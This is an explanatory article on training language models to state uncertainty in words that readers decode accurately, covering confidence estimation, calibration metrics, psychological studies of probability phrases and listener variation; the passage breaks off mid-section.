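# Training language models to express uncertainty in words that listeners decode correctly

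## From a model's confidence to a listener's estimate

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Some of the answers that models give to factual questions are wrong. When people might be wrong, they signal how sure they are with epistemic markers, which are words and phrases such as "probably", "I think" or "almost certainly". Language models use these markers too, and researchers have begun training models to choose them well. This is hard because a useful marker has to fit both the model's confidence and the reader's understanding of the word.

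Suppose a designer making a poster for a small museum asks a model when the museum opened, and the model answers 1908. Models usually generate answers by random sampling, so asking again can produce a different year. If 20 samples give 1908 fifteen times and other years five times, the share 15/20 = 0.75 is an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence, the probability it implicitly assigns to its own claim.

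*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) pairs ranges of confidence with English hedges, drawing on a meta-analysis of how people interpret them. In its table, confidence above 0.70 and up to 0.80 becomes "quite likely", so the model, with its confidence of 0.75, writes that the museum quite likely opened in 1908. The probability that the listener, here the designer, forms on reading this sentence is the decoded probability.

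The designer then acts on this estimate. If phoning the museum to check the date costs 20 euros of working time and reprinting a wrong poster costs 100, printing unchecked costs 100 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the date is right. Checking is therefore cheaper whenever p is below 0.80. A designer who decodes "quite likely" as 0.75 will check, while one who decodes it as 0.90 will print. If such dates are right three times in four, printing unchecked costs 25 euros on average, compared with 20 for checking.

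### Where the message can go wrong

A model's intrinsic confidence may not match its accuracy, a mismatch called here the accuracy gap. For example, fifteen of twenty samples might agree, but answers with that much agreement might be right only half the time. Current systems still have this gap. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of commercial models, Moore (2026) found that the models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

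A wording gap occurs when a model's words don't match its intrinsic confidence. For example, a model with 0.75 confidence in its answer may write "The museum opened in 1908" without hedging. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave five models from OpenAI and Google an ordinary question-answering prompt. None of them hedged at all, although even the highest average confidence on questions about obscure people and works was about 0.8.

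The listener may also take the words to mean something other than what was intended, which is a decoding gap. For example, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), reports that people use and read "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

Experiments often measure two of these gaps together. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence with the confidence of people who had read its explanation. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly picked correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the AUC was 0.75 for GPT-3.5's own probabilities and 0.59 for the confidence of people who read its default explanations. Some information was lost between model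 and reader, but this comparison doesn't show whether the explanations left it out or the readers missed it.

### Estimating intrinsic confidence

Researchers mostly estimate intrinsic confidence in one of three ways, which can disagree about the same answer.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence uses token probabilities. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter, these probabilities are nearly enough, and Steyvers and colleagues simply rescaled those for A, B, C and D to sum to one. Open questions are harder because, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of any one string is not the probability of the meaning. One workaround is to show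 the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token "true". But this measures how likely the model rates the answer to be true, which may differ from how often it would give that answer.

Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids the problem of phrasing. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models (those trained only to predict text) were well calibrated when they answered directly. Where about 70% of samples agreed, about 70% of the majority answers were right. They propose that this happens because pretraining tends to remove errors that are easy to fix. A model that puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time could lower its training loss by moving some probability elsewhere. This explanation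 requires that the model can predict, before the first token, how its answers will split.

Later training on human preferences or rewards often breaks the match between confidence and accuracy, usually by making models overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too. When base models reasoned before answering grade-school maths questions, their most common answer was nearly always right, but only a weak plurality of samples gave it, so agreement among samples understated accuracy. The good result for base models is therefore little reason to expect the same of the assistants people use, which have generally had the later training and often reason at length.

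For a third estimate, Yona and colleagues sampled 20 further answers and subtracted from one the share that contradicted the original claim. They preferred this to strict agreement because "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are different answers that do not conflict. In the museum example, if two of the five dissenting samples had read "in the early 1900s", agreement would still be 0.75, but only three samples would contradict 1908, so the estimate would be 17/20 = 0.85. In Eikema and colleagues' table, this changes the wording from "quite likely" to "very likely".

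Twenty samples also give only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 0.53 to 0.89, which overlaps four rows of that table, from "possible" to "very likely". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent this uncertainty by turning the counts into a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Fifteen out of 20 becomes Beta(15, 5) and three out of four becomes Beta(3, 1). Both have a mean of 0.75, but the second is much more spread out.

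More samples would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle what to count. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three estimators to the same reasoning traces. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of expert-level questions, average confidence was 0.82 with a method that uses the network's internal activations, 0.61 with token log-probabilities and 0.70 with resampling. Part of the spread comes from differences in scale. The raw log-probability measure is not a probability, so Gani and colleagues divide it by eight and cap the result at one. Any score that subtracts such a number from another depends on that choice.

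### Factual, faithful and listener calibration

Calibration means something different for each comparison along the way from model to listener. Two of these comparisons need a lexicon, a table that pairs uncertainty markers with probabilities, like that of Eikema and colleagues.

- **Factual calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims are correct. If the lexicon puts "quite likely" at 0.75, three quarters of the claims with that label should be true.
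- **Faithful calibration** is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the claim is correct.
- **Listener calibration** is agreement between decoded probabilities and how often the claims are correct. Of the claims that listeners put at 0.75 after reading, three quarters should be true.

A model can have one of these without the others. The figures below are invented, and each row describes a model that makes many claims of the same kind.

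| Model | Intrinsic confidence | Marker (lexicon value) | Decoded probability | Share correct | Factual | Faithful | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | "certain" (0.95) | 0.95 | 0.60 | no | yes | no |
| B | 0.95 | "likely" (0.60) | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.75 | "quite likely" (0.75) | 0.90 | 0.75 | yes | yes | no |
| D | 0.75 | "certain" (0.95) | 0.75 | 0.75 | no | no | yes |

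Model D overstates its confidence, but its listeners have learned to discount what it says, so their estimates end up accurate. A new listener who takes "certain" at face value will be misled.

People disagree about the right target when they compare models A and B. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is very confident in them. Factual calibration would have it write "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which misreports its internal state. They also make the practical objection that a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones can only be factually calibrated by hedging everything equally, which makes the hedges useless. Both points are fair, but the designer with the poster is still better off with model B. Eikema and colleagues leave correctness to the model's initial training and use their own method only to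 align hedges with the resulting distribution of answers. This works for a listener only to the extent that agreement among samples tracks the truth, so the accuracy gap has to be small first.

To score faithfulness, Yona and colleagues split a response into N assertions and compare the decisiveness D of each with the intrinsic confidence C:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|D(a_n) - C(a_n)\right|$$

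With C = 0.75, "quite likely" at D = 0.75 scores 1, and an unhedged statement at D = 1 scores 0.75, which is a small penalty. A model that never hedges therefore gets a score equal to its average confidence, which may be high. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues also average the score within bands of confidence and then across the bands, which gives a model that never hedges about 0.5.

Their D is the probability an agent would give the assertion based on the text alone. In practice, another language model estimates it, after being checked against survey data on how people read such phrases. The faithfulness score therefore already includes an approximate average listener and reflects part of the decoding gap. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, raise the alternative that a model might consistently use "perhaps"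 whenever its confidence is high. That would be faithful by the model's own lexicon, but it wouldn't help a listener who didn't know how the model uses the word.

Papers on this subject use the same terms to mean different things. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) uses "linguistic calibration" to mean that verbal doubt or confidence matches the likelihood of being correct, which is factual calibration. (Only 14% of the studied chatbot's confident answers to trivia questions were right.) *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase to mean that readers can make calibrated forecasts from the text, which is listener calibration. Yeh and colleagues use it for rewriting hedges so that perceived confidence matches correctness. They define "faithfulness" by how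 little the truth surprises a reader, without considering the model's intrinsic confidence.

### Scoring confidence

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort N answers into M bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

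Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. For 100 invented answers with three markers:

| Marker | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possible" | 0.50 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "quite likely" | 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| "certain" | 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.11. With decoded probabilities in the confidence column, the same sum measures listener calibration.

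ECE depends on the bins. Merging the first two rows lowers it to 0.09, because underconfidence in one row offsets overconfidence in the other. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that the number of bins is critical and that, without assumptions, no estimator can reliably recover the underlying error from finite data. With a short list of markers, each marker can serve as a bin, but decoded probabilities can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so their bins must be chosen.

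*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a worse defect. A model can reach an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. In the table, 69 of 100 answers are right, so a model that wrote "69%" after every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the listener couldn't use those numbers to decide which answers to check.

Proper scoring rules catch this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Let Y be 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not, let p be the true probability that it is correct, and let q be the reported one. The Brier score is a penalty, (q − Y)², and the log score is a reward, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.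 Their expected values are:

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-Y)^2] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p), \text{ smallest only at } q=p$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\log\text{ score}] = p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q), \text{ with slope } \frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q}=0 \text{ only at } q=p$$

The second curve is concave, so that point is its maximum. If p is 0.75, the average Brier loss is 0.1875 for reporting 0.75 and 0.2275 for reporting 0.95. The Brier score also distinguishes the two ways of reaching zero ECE in the table. The average loss is 0.214 for reporting 0.69 throughout and 0.205 for reporting 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 for the three groups.

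Some proper rules are not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a score that distinguishes forecasts only by whether they are above or below a threshold. The designer's choice between phoning and printing works the same way, with a threshold of 0.80. Decoded probabilities of 0.81 and 0.99 lead to the same poster, so the outcome of that one decision provides little evidence of how well the wording worked.

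### Why use words when numbers exist

The model could just write "75%". In the survey by Ulmer and colleagues, 61% of methods express confidence in numbers, which are easy to extract and score. One reason to use words instead is that they fit ordinary conversation and can indicate where the doubt comes from. A number can also suggest more precision than the estimate has, as "75%" would if it came from 20 samples, and listeners who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread it.

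Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer words while the people they address tend to prefer numbers, though speakers also lean towards numbers in fields such as medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can have serious consequences. Numbers do not remove all ambiguity, since people tend to take a round figure like 50% as approximate, but they leave far less room for disagreement than "possible" does.

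## How the meaning of a probability word is measured

A lexicon that pairs "quite likely" with 0.75 needs evidence that people read the phrase that way. Psychologists have collected such evidence since the 1960s, at first by asking people for one number per word, and later by asking how well a word fits each of several probabilities.

### One number, then three

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, had 188 people assign probabilities to 41 words and phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79, within the range Eikema and colleagues give it, and "quite unlikely" at 0.11. If the two phrases were symmetric around 0.5, "quite unlikely" would have been 0.21, so low-probability phrases need to be measured separately.

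A single number per word doesn't show the range of probabilities the word covers. Two people may both give 70% for "likely" when one would accept the word for anything from 55% to 85% and the other only for 68% to 72%. Later surveys therefore ask for a lowest, a best and a highest value. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 809 people questions such as "To you, what does the probability phrase 'almost no chance' mean?", with no surrounding sentence to influence the answer. Some people give a best value outside their own limits. Wintle and colleagues reordered such answers in their main experiment, while Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, excluded them.

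Three numbers are enough to draw a simple membership function, a curve that gives, for each probability, how well the word describes it. Ho and colleagues set the curve to 0 at the lowest value L, 1 at the best value B and 0 again at the highest value U, and join the points with straight lines:

$$\mu(p) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p-L}{B-L} & L < p \le B \\[2mm] \dfrac{U-p}{U-B} & B < p < U \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

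For someone who answers 55, 70 and 85 for "likely", the membership of 65% is (65 − 55)/(70 − 55) = 10/15, or about 0.67. The membership of 75% is also about 0.67, and the membership of 90% is 0. The straight lines between the answers are an assumption, since nobody asked this person about 65%.

### Judging a word against probabilities people can see

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, had people judge how well words described probabilities shown on spinners. A spinner is a circle with two coloured sectors, and the size of a sector shows a probability without a number. In one task, people judged which of two probabilities a word described better, and by how much. In a second task, they saw one probability and judged which of two words described it better.

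In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) tested this kind of pair comparison against a simpler direct rating. Twenty graduate students judged five phrases each. In the direct version, a phrase such as "rather likely" appeared on a screen above a red and yellow spinner, and the student used a joystick to move an arrow along a line. The far right meant that the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow very well, and the far left meant not at all. Each phrase appeared twice with each of six probabilities, which ran from 0.50 to 0.95 for high-probability phrases. The average arrow position at each probability gave one point on the student's curve for that phrase.

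In the pair-comparison version, two spinners appeared under the phrase and the student moved the arrow towards the one it described better, going further when the preference was stronger. Six spinners make 15 pairs. Let R(i, j) be the arrow's position, from 1 (all the way towards spinner i) to 0 (all the way towards spinner j). Rapoport and colleagues convert each position into a difference and average the differences for each spinner, counting its comparison with itself as zero:

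$$D(i,j) = 2R(i,j) - 1, \qquad v(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D(i,j)$$

Suppose there are three spinners, at 0.59, 0.77 and 0.95, and the phrase is "likely". A student puts the arrow at 0.8 in favour of 0.77 over 0.59, at 0.6 in favour of 0.77 over 0.95, and at 0.7 in favour of 0.95 over 0.59. The differences are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, so the spinners at 0.59, 0.77 and 0.95 score −0.33, 0.27 and 0.07. Stretching these scores to run from 0 to 1 gives memberships of 0, 1 and 0.67. The method determines only the relative spacing, so the 0 means that 0.59 fitted worst of the three, and "likely" might still describe it to some degree.

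Pair comparisons also allow a consistency check that direct ratings don't. If a person's answers reflect differences on a single scale, and they judge that a word describes one spinner clearly better than a second and the second clearly better than a third, they should report a larger difference between the first and third than between either of the other pairs. Wallsten and colleagues found that people's answers satisfied conditions of this kind well.

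The curves were also stable. Rapoport and colleagues had students repeat their judgments in another session, usually a day or two later, and the correlation between sessions averaged 0.86 for both methods. As in the 1986 experiments, different students had very different curves for the same phrase. Careless answering can't explain most of this variation, because each student's curve stayed much the same between sessions.

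About 90% of the curves rose, fell or had a single peak, which are the shapes that make sense for a probability word. Among the curves that only rose or only fell, 44 of the 46 for high phrases such as "probable" and "very likely" rose, and all 42 for low phrases fell. The 40 curves for "possible", two per student, varied more: 22 had a single peak, six rose, three fell and nine had no simple shape.

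The two methods gave different estimates of how vague the words are. In 52 of 100 comparisons, direct rating gave a higher curve almost everywhere, which makes the word seem to cover more probabilities, and the reverse was much rarer. When the students ranked the six spinners from best to worst fit, their rankings correlated slightly better with pair comparison (0.88) than with direct rating (0.82). Direct rating therefore probably exaggerates vagueness somewhat. But it needs far fewer judgments, and Rapoport and colleagues consider it good enough for many practical purposes.

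The study also tested whether the curve for a modified phrase can be predicted from the curve for the plain word. One proposal is that "very" raises each membership to a power. If that power is 2, a probability with a membership of 0.5 in "likely" has a membership of 0.25 in "very likely". This worked for seven of the ten students whose curve for the plain word only rose or only fell. "Rather" had no consistent effect, so a lexicon that includes "rather likely" needs separate data for it.

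### Turning curves into a lexicon

To build a lexicon, Ho and colleagues drew a triangle for each person and word, then averaged each word's triangle heights across people at 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. If a second person answers 40, 60 and 80 for "likely", that person's membership at 65% is 0.75, and the average with the first person's 0.67 is 0.71. The lexicon assigns each probability to the word whose average curve is highest there, so the cut-off between two neighbouring words is where their curves cross.

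A second method uses only the best values. It counts how many people gave each number as their best value for a word, and places the cut-off where the counts for neighbouring words cross. The two methods can give different cut-offs because only the first depends on the lowest and highest values. Suppose "likely" has the triangle 55, 70, 85 and "very likely" has 70, 85, 95. The triangles cross at 77.5%. If the lowest value for "very likely" drops to 50, the crossing moves to 74.5%, even though both best values are unchanged.

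The table shows the results as percentages, based on about 340 Americans per phrase, next to the definitions used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

| Phrase | IPCC definition | Best values only | Membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90 | 65–100 | 75–100 |
| Likely | above 66 | 45–65 | 40–75 |
| Unlikely | below 33 | 15–45 | 15–40 |
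| Very unlikely | below 10 | 0–15 | 0–15 |

A language model with a confidence of 0.70 would write "very likely" if it used the third column and "likely" if it used the fourth, although both columns come from the same survey.

To compare the lexicons, Ho and colleagues counted how often British and Australian readers of IPCC sentences gave a best value for a phrase that fell inside the lexicon's range for it. The averages were 40% for the lexicon built from best values and 43% for the one built from membership functions. The IPCC's own definitions averaged 27% in Britain and 25% in Australia, even though readers could consult the IPCC table while answering. Some of this gain was guaranteed, because a range of 75–100 for "very likely" contains the IPCC's range of above 90 and so had to include at least as many answers.

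The gap between the two methods also depends on how many phrases the lexicon contains. In a second study, 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each of eight phrases fitted every multiple of 10% from 0% to 100%, which avoids assuming a triangle. Ho and colleagues then checked the resulting lexicons against the judgments of 27 British analysts. With all eight phrases, the membership method placed 79% of judgments in the right range and the best-value method 58%. The best values for neighbouring phrases were so close together that the best-value method gave "very likely" a range of only 75–80%, which contained 29% of the judgments of that phrase. Dropping "almost certain" and "remote chance" widened the range to 75–100%, which contained 83%. The membership method then placed 79% of all judgments correctly and the best-value method 78%. The two methods also produced similar lexicons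 in Wintle and colleagues' larger public sample.

Overlap between curves can show in advance which words are too close in meaning. *Different or the Same?* (Bocklisch, 2019) asked 133 people, mostly students, for the typical, lowest and highest values of 11 German frequency expressions. Each pair of resulting curves was scored from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully separate). "Frequently" and "predominantly" scored 0.20. Other ratings, of how similar the words seemed, suggested that a pair must score about 0.71 to count as different in meaning. Merging the words that scored below this left seven categories.

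Rapoport and colleagues, however, call averaging across people meaningless. If one person's triangle for "possible" runs from 10 to 50 with a peak at 30, and another's runs from 50 to 90 with a peak at 70, the average has two humps and drops to zero at 50, which describes neither of them. But a writer who addresses many readers still has to choose one word. The CIA article *Def of Estimative Expressions* contains an early defence of common definitions on these grounds: if two thirds of users and readers take "probably" to mean odds of 6 to 8 out of 10, that range is a more useful definition than one made of other probability words. An average curve can help the writer choose a word because it summarises a population, even if it doesn't match any one listener's meaning.

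### From how well a word fits to what the speaker believes

A membership of 0.67 for "likely" at 65% means that the word fits that probability fairly well, not that someone who says "likely" has a 67% chance of believing 65%. In the triangle above, the memberships at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80% add up to 3, whereas the probabilities of competing possibilities can't add up to more than 1.

A listener who hears a word has to work backwards from it to the speaker's probability. Let w be the word and p the speaker's probability for the claim. Bayes' rule gives

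$$P(p \mid w) \propto P(w \mid p)\,P(p)$$

Here P(w | p) is how often a speaker who believes the probability is p would choose the word w, and P(p) is the listener's prior, or how plausible the listener found each value of p before hearing the word. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to sum to one.

Membership functions can help predict P(w | p), the probability that a speaker uses word w for probability p. In Wallsten and colleagues' second task, people chose between words for a given probability, and the membership functions from the first task predicted their choices satisfactorily. The simplest model therefore makes P(w | p) proportional to w's membership value at p, though speakers don't always use the word that fits best.

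The designer with the museum poster phones to check the date whenever the date's decoded probability is below 0.80. Suppose this designer's triangle for "quite likely" has a lowest value of 50, a best value of 75 and a highest value of 100, and the model's confidence can take only five values. The table shows the calculation for two priors, one even and one for a designer who expects the model to be confident about museum dates.

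| Model's confidence p | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of "quite likely" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Even prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| After "quite likely" | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.08 | **0.75** |
| Prior expecting confidence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| After "quite likely" | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.24 | **0.83** |

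For example, for p = 0.85 under the second prior, the product is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, and dividing it by 0.42, the sum of all five products, gives 0.43. If the designer trusts the model's confidence, the averages in bold are the decoded probabilities. The designer phones in the first case and prints in the second, even though the word and its membership function are the same.

Bocklisch notes that scaling a membership function so that its area is one turns it into a probability distribution. Under the simple model above, this is equivalent to assuming an even prior. A lexicon value from such a curve is therefore right for listeners with no expectations about the subject, but listeners who do have expectations can still misread a model trained on it.

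### Why the words a speaker didn't use matter

If someone says that the next ball from an urn will probably be red, most listeners conclude that it isn't certain. Nothing in the meaning of "probably" has to exclude certainty. The listener can reason that a speaker who was certain would have said "certainly". The rational speech act framework turns this reasoning into equations. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its basic form, which has three layers:

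$$P_{L_0}(p \mid w) \propto [\![w]\!](p)\,P(p)$$

$$P_{S}(w \mid p) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(p \mid w) - C(w)]\big)$$

$$P_{L_1}(p \mid w) \propto P_{S}(w \mid p)\,P(p)$$

The first line describes a literal listener, who keeps only the probabilities at which the word is true. ⟦w⟧(p) is 1 if the word is true at p and 0 if it isn't, although the equations also work with intermediate values. The second line describes a speaker, who prefers words that would lead this listener to the right p and that have a low penalty C(w). The higher α is, the more often the speaker chooses the best word. The third line is Bayes' rule from the previous section, with P(w | p) taken from the speaker model.

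Suppose an urn holds ten balls, the speaker knows how many are red, and the only available words are "possibly", "probably" and "certainly". Suppose also that "possibly" is true when the share of red balls is above 0.25, "probably" when it is above 0.55, and "certainly" when it is above 0.95. "Possibly" then covers three to ten red balls, "probably" six to ten, and "certainly" only ten. A literal listener with a uniform prior over the number of red balls gives each number covered by the word a probability of 1/8 after "possibly" and 1/5 after "probably". With α = 1 and no costs, a speaker who knows of seven red balls chooses "possibly" and "probably" in the ratio 1/8 to 1/5, so "possibly" has a probability of 0.38. With three, four or five red balls, only "possibly" is true, so its probability is 1. With ten, its probability is 0.09.

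A listener who takes these choices into account has an average estimate of 0.53 for the share of red balls after hearing "possibly", compared with 0.65 for the literal listener. If the speaker had no other words, this listener's estimate would also be 0.65. Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021), in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, stress that such predictions depend strongly on which alternatives the modeller assumes. How someone interprets a hedge in a language model's answer also depends strongly on the alternatives they assume, and they usually don't know which hedges the model could have chosen.

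This account offers a second explanation for membership functions that peak in the middle. "Possible" might be a poor description of 90%, or it might be true of 90% but seem odd because "very likely" would be more informative. People who rate how well a word fits may already be thinking of better words. If so, using their curves as the literal meanings in the first equation would count the effect of those better words twice.

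### A test with urns

The thresholds in the example are rounded from estimates in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty* (Herbstritt and Franke, 2018), which tested whether the framework predicts how people use and interpret such words. Eighty-nine participants acted as speakers, and in most conditions they saw only some of the balls in the urn. For example, they learned that they had drawn four of the ten balls and that three of the four were red. They then completed the sentence "The next ball will … be red" with "certainly", "probably", "possibly", "probably not" or "certainly not".

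The amount of evidence affected the choice of word. After seeing six red balls out of eight, people reliably chose "probably". After three out of four, the same share, they split almost equally between "probably" and "possibly". A statistical model that used both the number of balls drawn and the number of red ones explained the choices better than models that used only the average or the most likely value of people's beliefs. A language model's estimated confidence is 0.75 whether it gives the same answer in 15 of 20 samples or in three of four, but a human speaker with evidence that differed this much might choose different words.

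To handle incomplete evidence, Herbstritt and Franke changed the speaker's rule. The usual generalisation of the logarithm in the second equation gives a word an infinite penalty if it rules out any state that the speaker considers possible. Someone who has seen three red balls out of four can't exclude an urn with only three red balls, where "probably" is false, and so could never say "probably". Herbstritt and Franke instead scored words by the Hellinger distance between the speaker's beliefs P and the literal listener's beliefs Q over the possible numbers of red balls s:

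$$HD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_s \left(\sqrt{P(s)}-\sqrt{Q(s)}\right)^2}$$

This distance is never infinite, so words that are probably true remain available.

Another 145 participants played the listener. After reading a message, they estimated how many balls in the urn were red, or guessed how many balls the speaker had drawn and how many of those were red. The most common estimate was five red balls after "possibly" and six or seven after "probably". Herbstritt and Franke inferred the thresholds from the speakers' and listeners' answers together. The inferred thresholds were 0.25 for "possibly", 0.55 for "probably" and 0.95 for "certainly", with 95% intervals of about 0.20–0.30, 0.50–0.59 and 0.90–1.00.

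The model's predictions correlated with the data at 0.86 for speakers' choices of word and 0.74 for listeners' estimates of the number of red balls. The thresholds were fitted to these same answers, so the correlations don't show how well the model would predict new ones. The model also predicted more cautious wording than people used. When speakers had seen the whole urn and seven or eight of the ten balls were red, it predicted "possibly" too often and "probably" too rarely.

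In a further experiment, participants used and interpreted combinations such as "certainly likely" and "might be likely". Listeners estimated 7.1 red balls on average after "certainly likely", 6.4 after "likely" alone and 5.4 after "might be likely". They also thought the speaker had drawn more balls when the phrase was "certainly likely" (6.5) than when it was "might be likely" (5.5), so they took the outer word ("certainly" or "might") partly as a sign of how much evidence the speaker had.

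## How much listeners differ, and why

A threshold such as 0.55 for "probably" describes a group of listeners, and an individual listener's threshold may be far from it. Training a model to write for many people requires knowing how far individuals differ from the group, and whether the differences follow a pattern that the model can correct for.

### The size of the disagreement

In 2018, 881 Dutch speakers used a slider from 0 to 100% to give a percentage for each of 29 Dutch expressions common on a popular news site. Each expression appeared in a neutral sentence, such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked". The table shows the range of the middle 90% of answers for three of the expressions, translated into English.

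| Expression | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|
| "sometimes" | 11–55% |
| "probable" | 41–86% |
| "almost always" | 70–96% |

People disagreed most about words near the middle of the scale, such as "maybe" and "possible", where the ranges were 42 to 50 points wide, compared with about 20 points for "always", "certain" and "impossible". Most participants had a university education, so a more varied group might disagree more.

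Listeners differ by a similar amount on English words. In their main experiment, Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people, just over half of them from Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan "will very likely continue to deteriorate". For each sentence, people estimated the probability that the report's writers had in mind, giving a lowest, best and highest value. The best values for "likely" averaged 73%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 13 points. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about three in ten listeners decode "likely" as 80% or more. In the museum example, where checking the date is worthwhile below 0.80, those listeners would print the poster and the others would phone to check.

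Climate reports are the most widely studied case. Budescu, Broomell and Por had 223 people at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report (*Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, 2009). The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%, but a quarter of the participants put it below 70%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most participants read "very likely" as about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The average for "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as below 10%, was 41%, according to *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014).

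Some of these figures may reflect how the sentences were worded as much as how readers understood the probability terms. Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences in the 2009 experiment to get enough low-probability examples. One of the reworded sentences said it was very unlikely that heat waves and heavy rain "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who overlooks one of the two negatives will answer about 90% instead of 10%. If a quarter of readers did that and the rest answered 10%, the average would be 30%, even though nobody thought "very unlikely" meant 30%.

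### What listeners agree on

Groups agree much better on the order of the words and their approximate probabilities. In the intelligence sentences, "unlikely" averaged 29% and "likely" 73%. This 44-point difference is large compared with the standard deviations of 21 and 13. When Wintle and colleagues asked about the words on their own, the averages matched the official US definitions reasonably well, almost perfectly for "roughly even chance" and less closely for "likely" and "unlikely".

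The averages are also similar across decades and languages. The Dutch words for "likely" and "unlikely" averaged 75% and 16% in the 2018 survey, while the English words had averaged 72% and 18% among Lichtenstein and Newman's American participants half a century earlier. Ten of the Dutch expressions had also appeared in a 1992 survey, and the averages for nine of them differed by no more than three points.

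Individuals order the words less consistently than these averages suggest. When Budescu and colleagues gave people text without numbers, 64% of them put at least one pair of the IPCC's words in the wrong order, and the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The double negatives probably explain part of this. When a model uses these words, we can expect most people to find "likely" much more probable than "unlikely", but not all of them to distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely".

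### Stable differences and passing ones

Two people may give different numbers because they use the word differently, or because people answer a little differently each time. Only the first kind of difference would help a model that tried to learn a listener's habits. Let R be the probability that listener i decodes from a word on occasion t:

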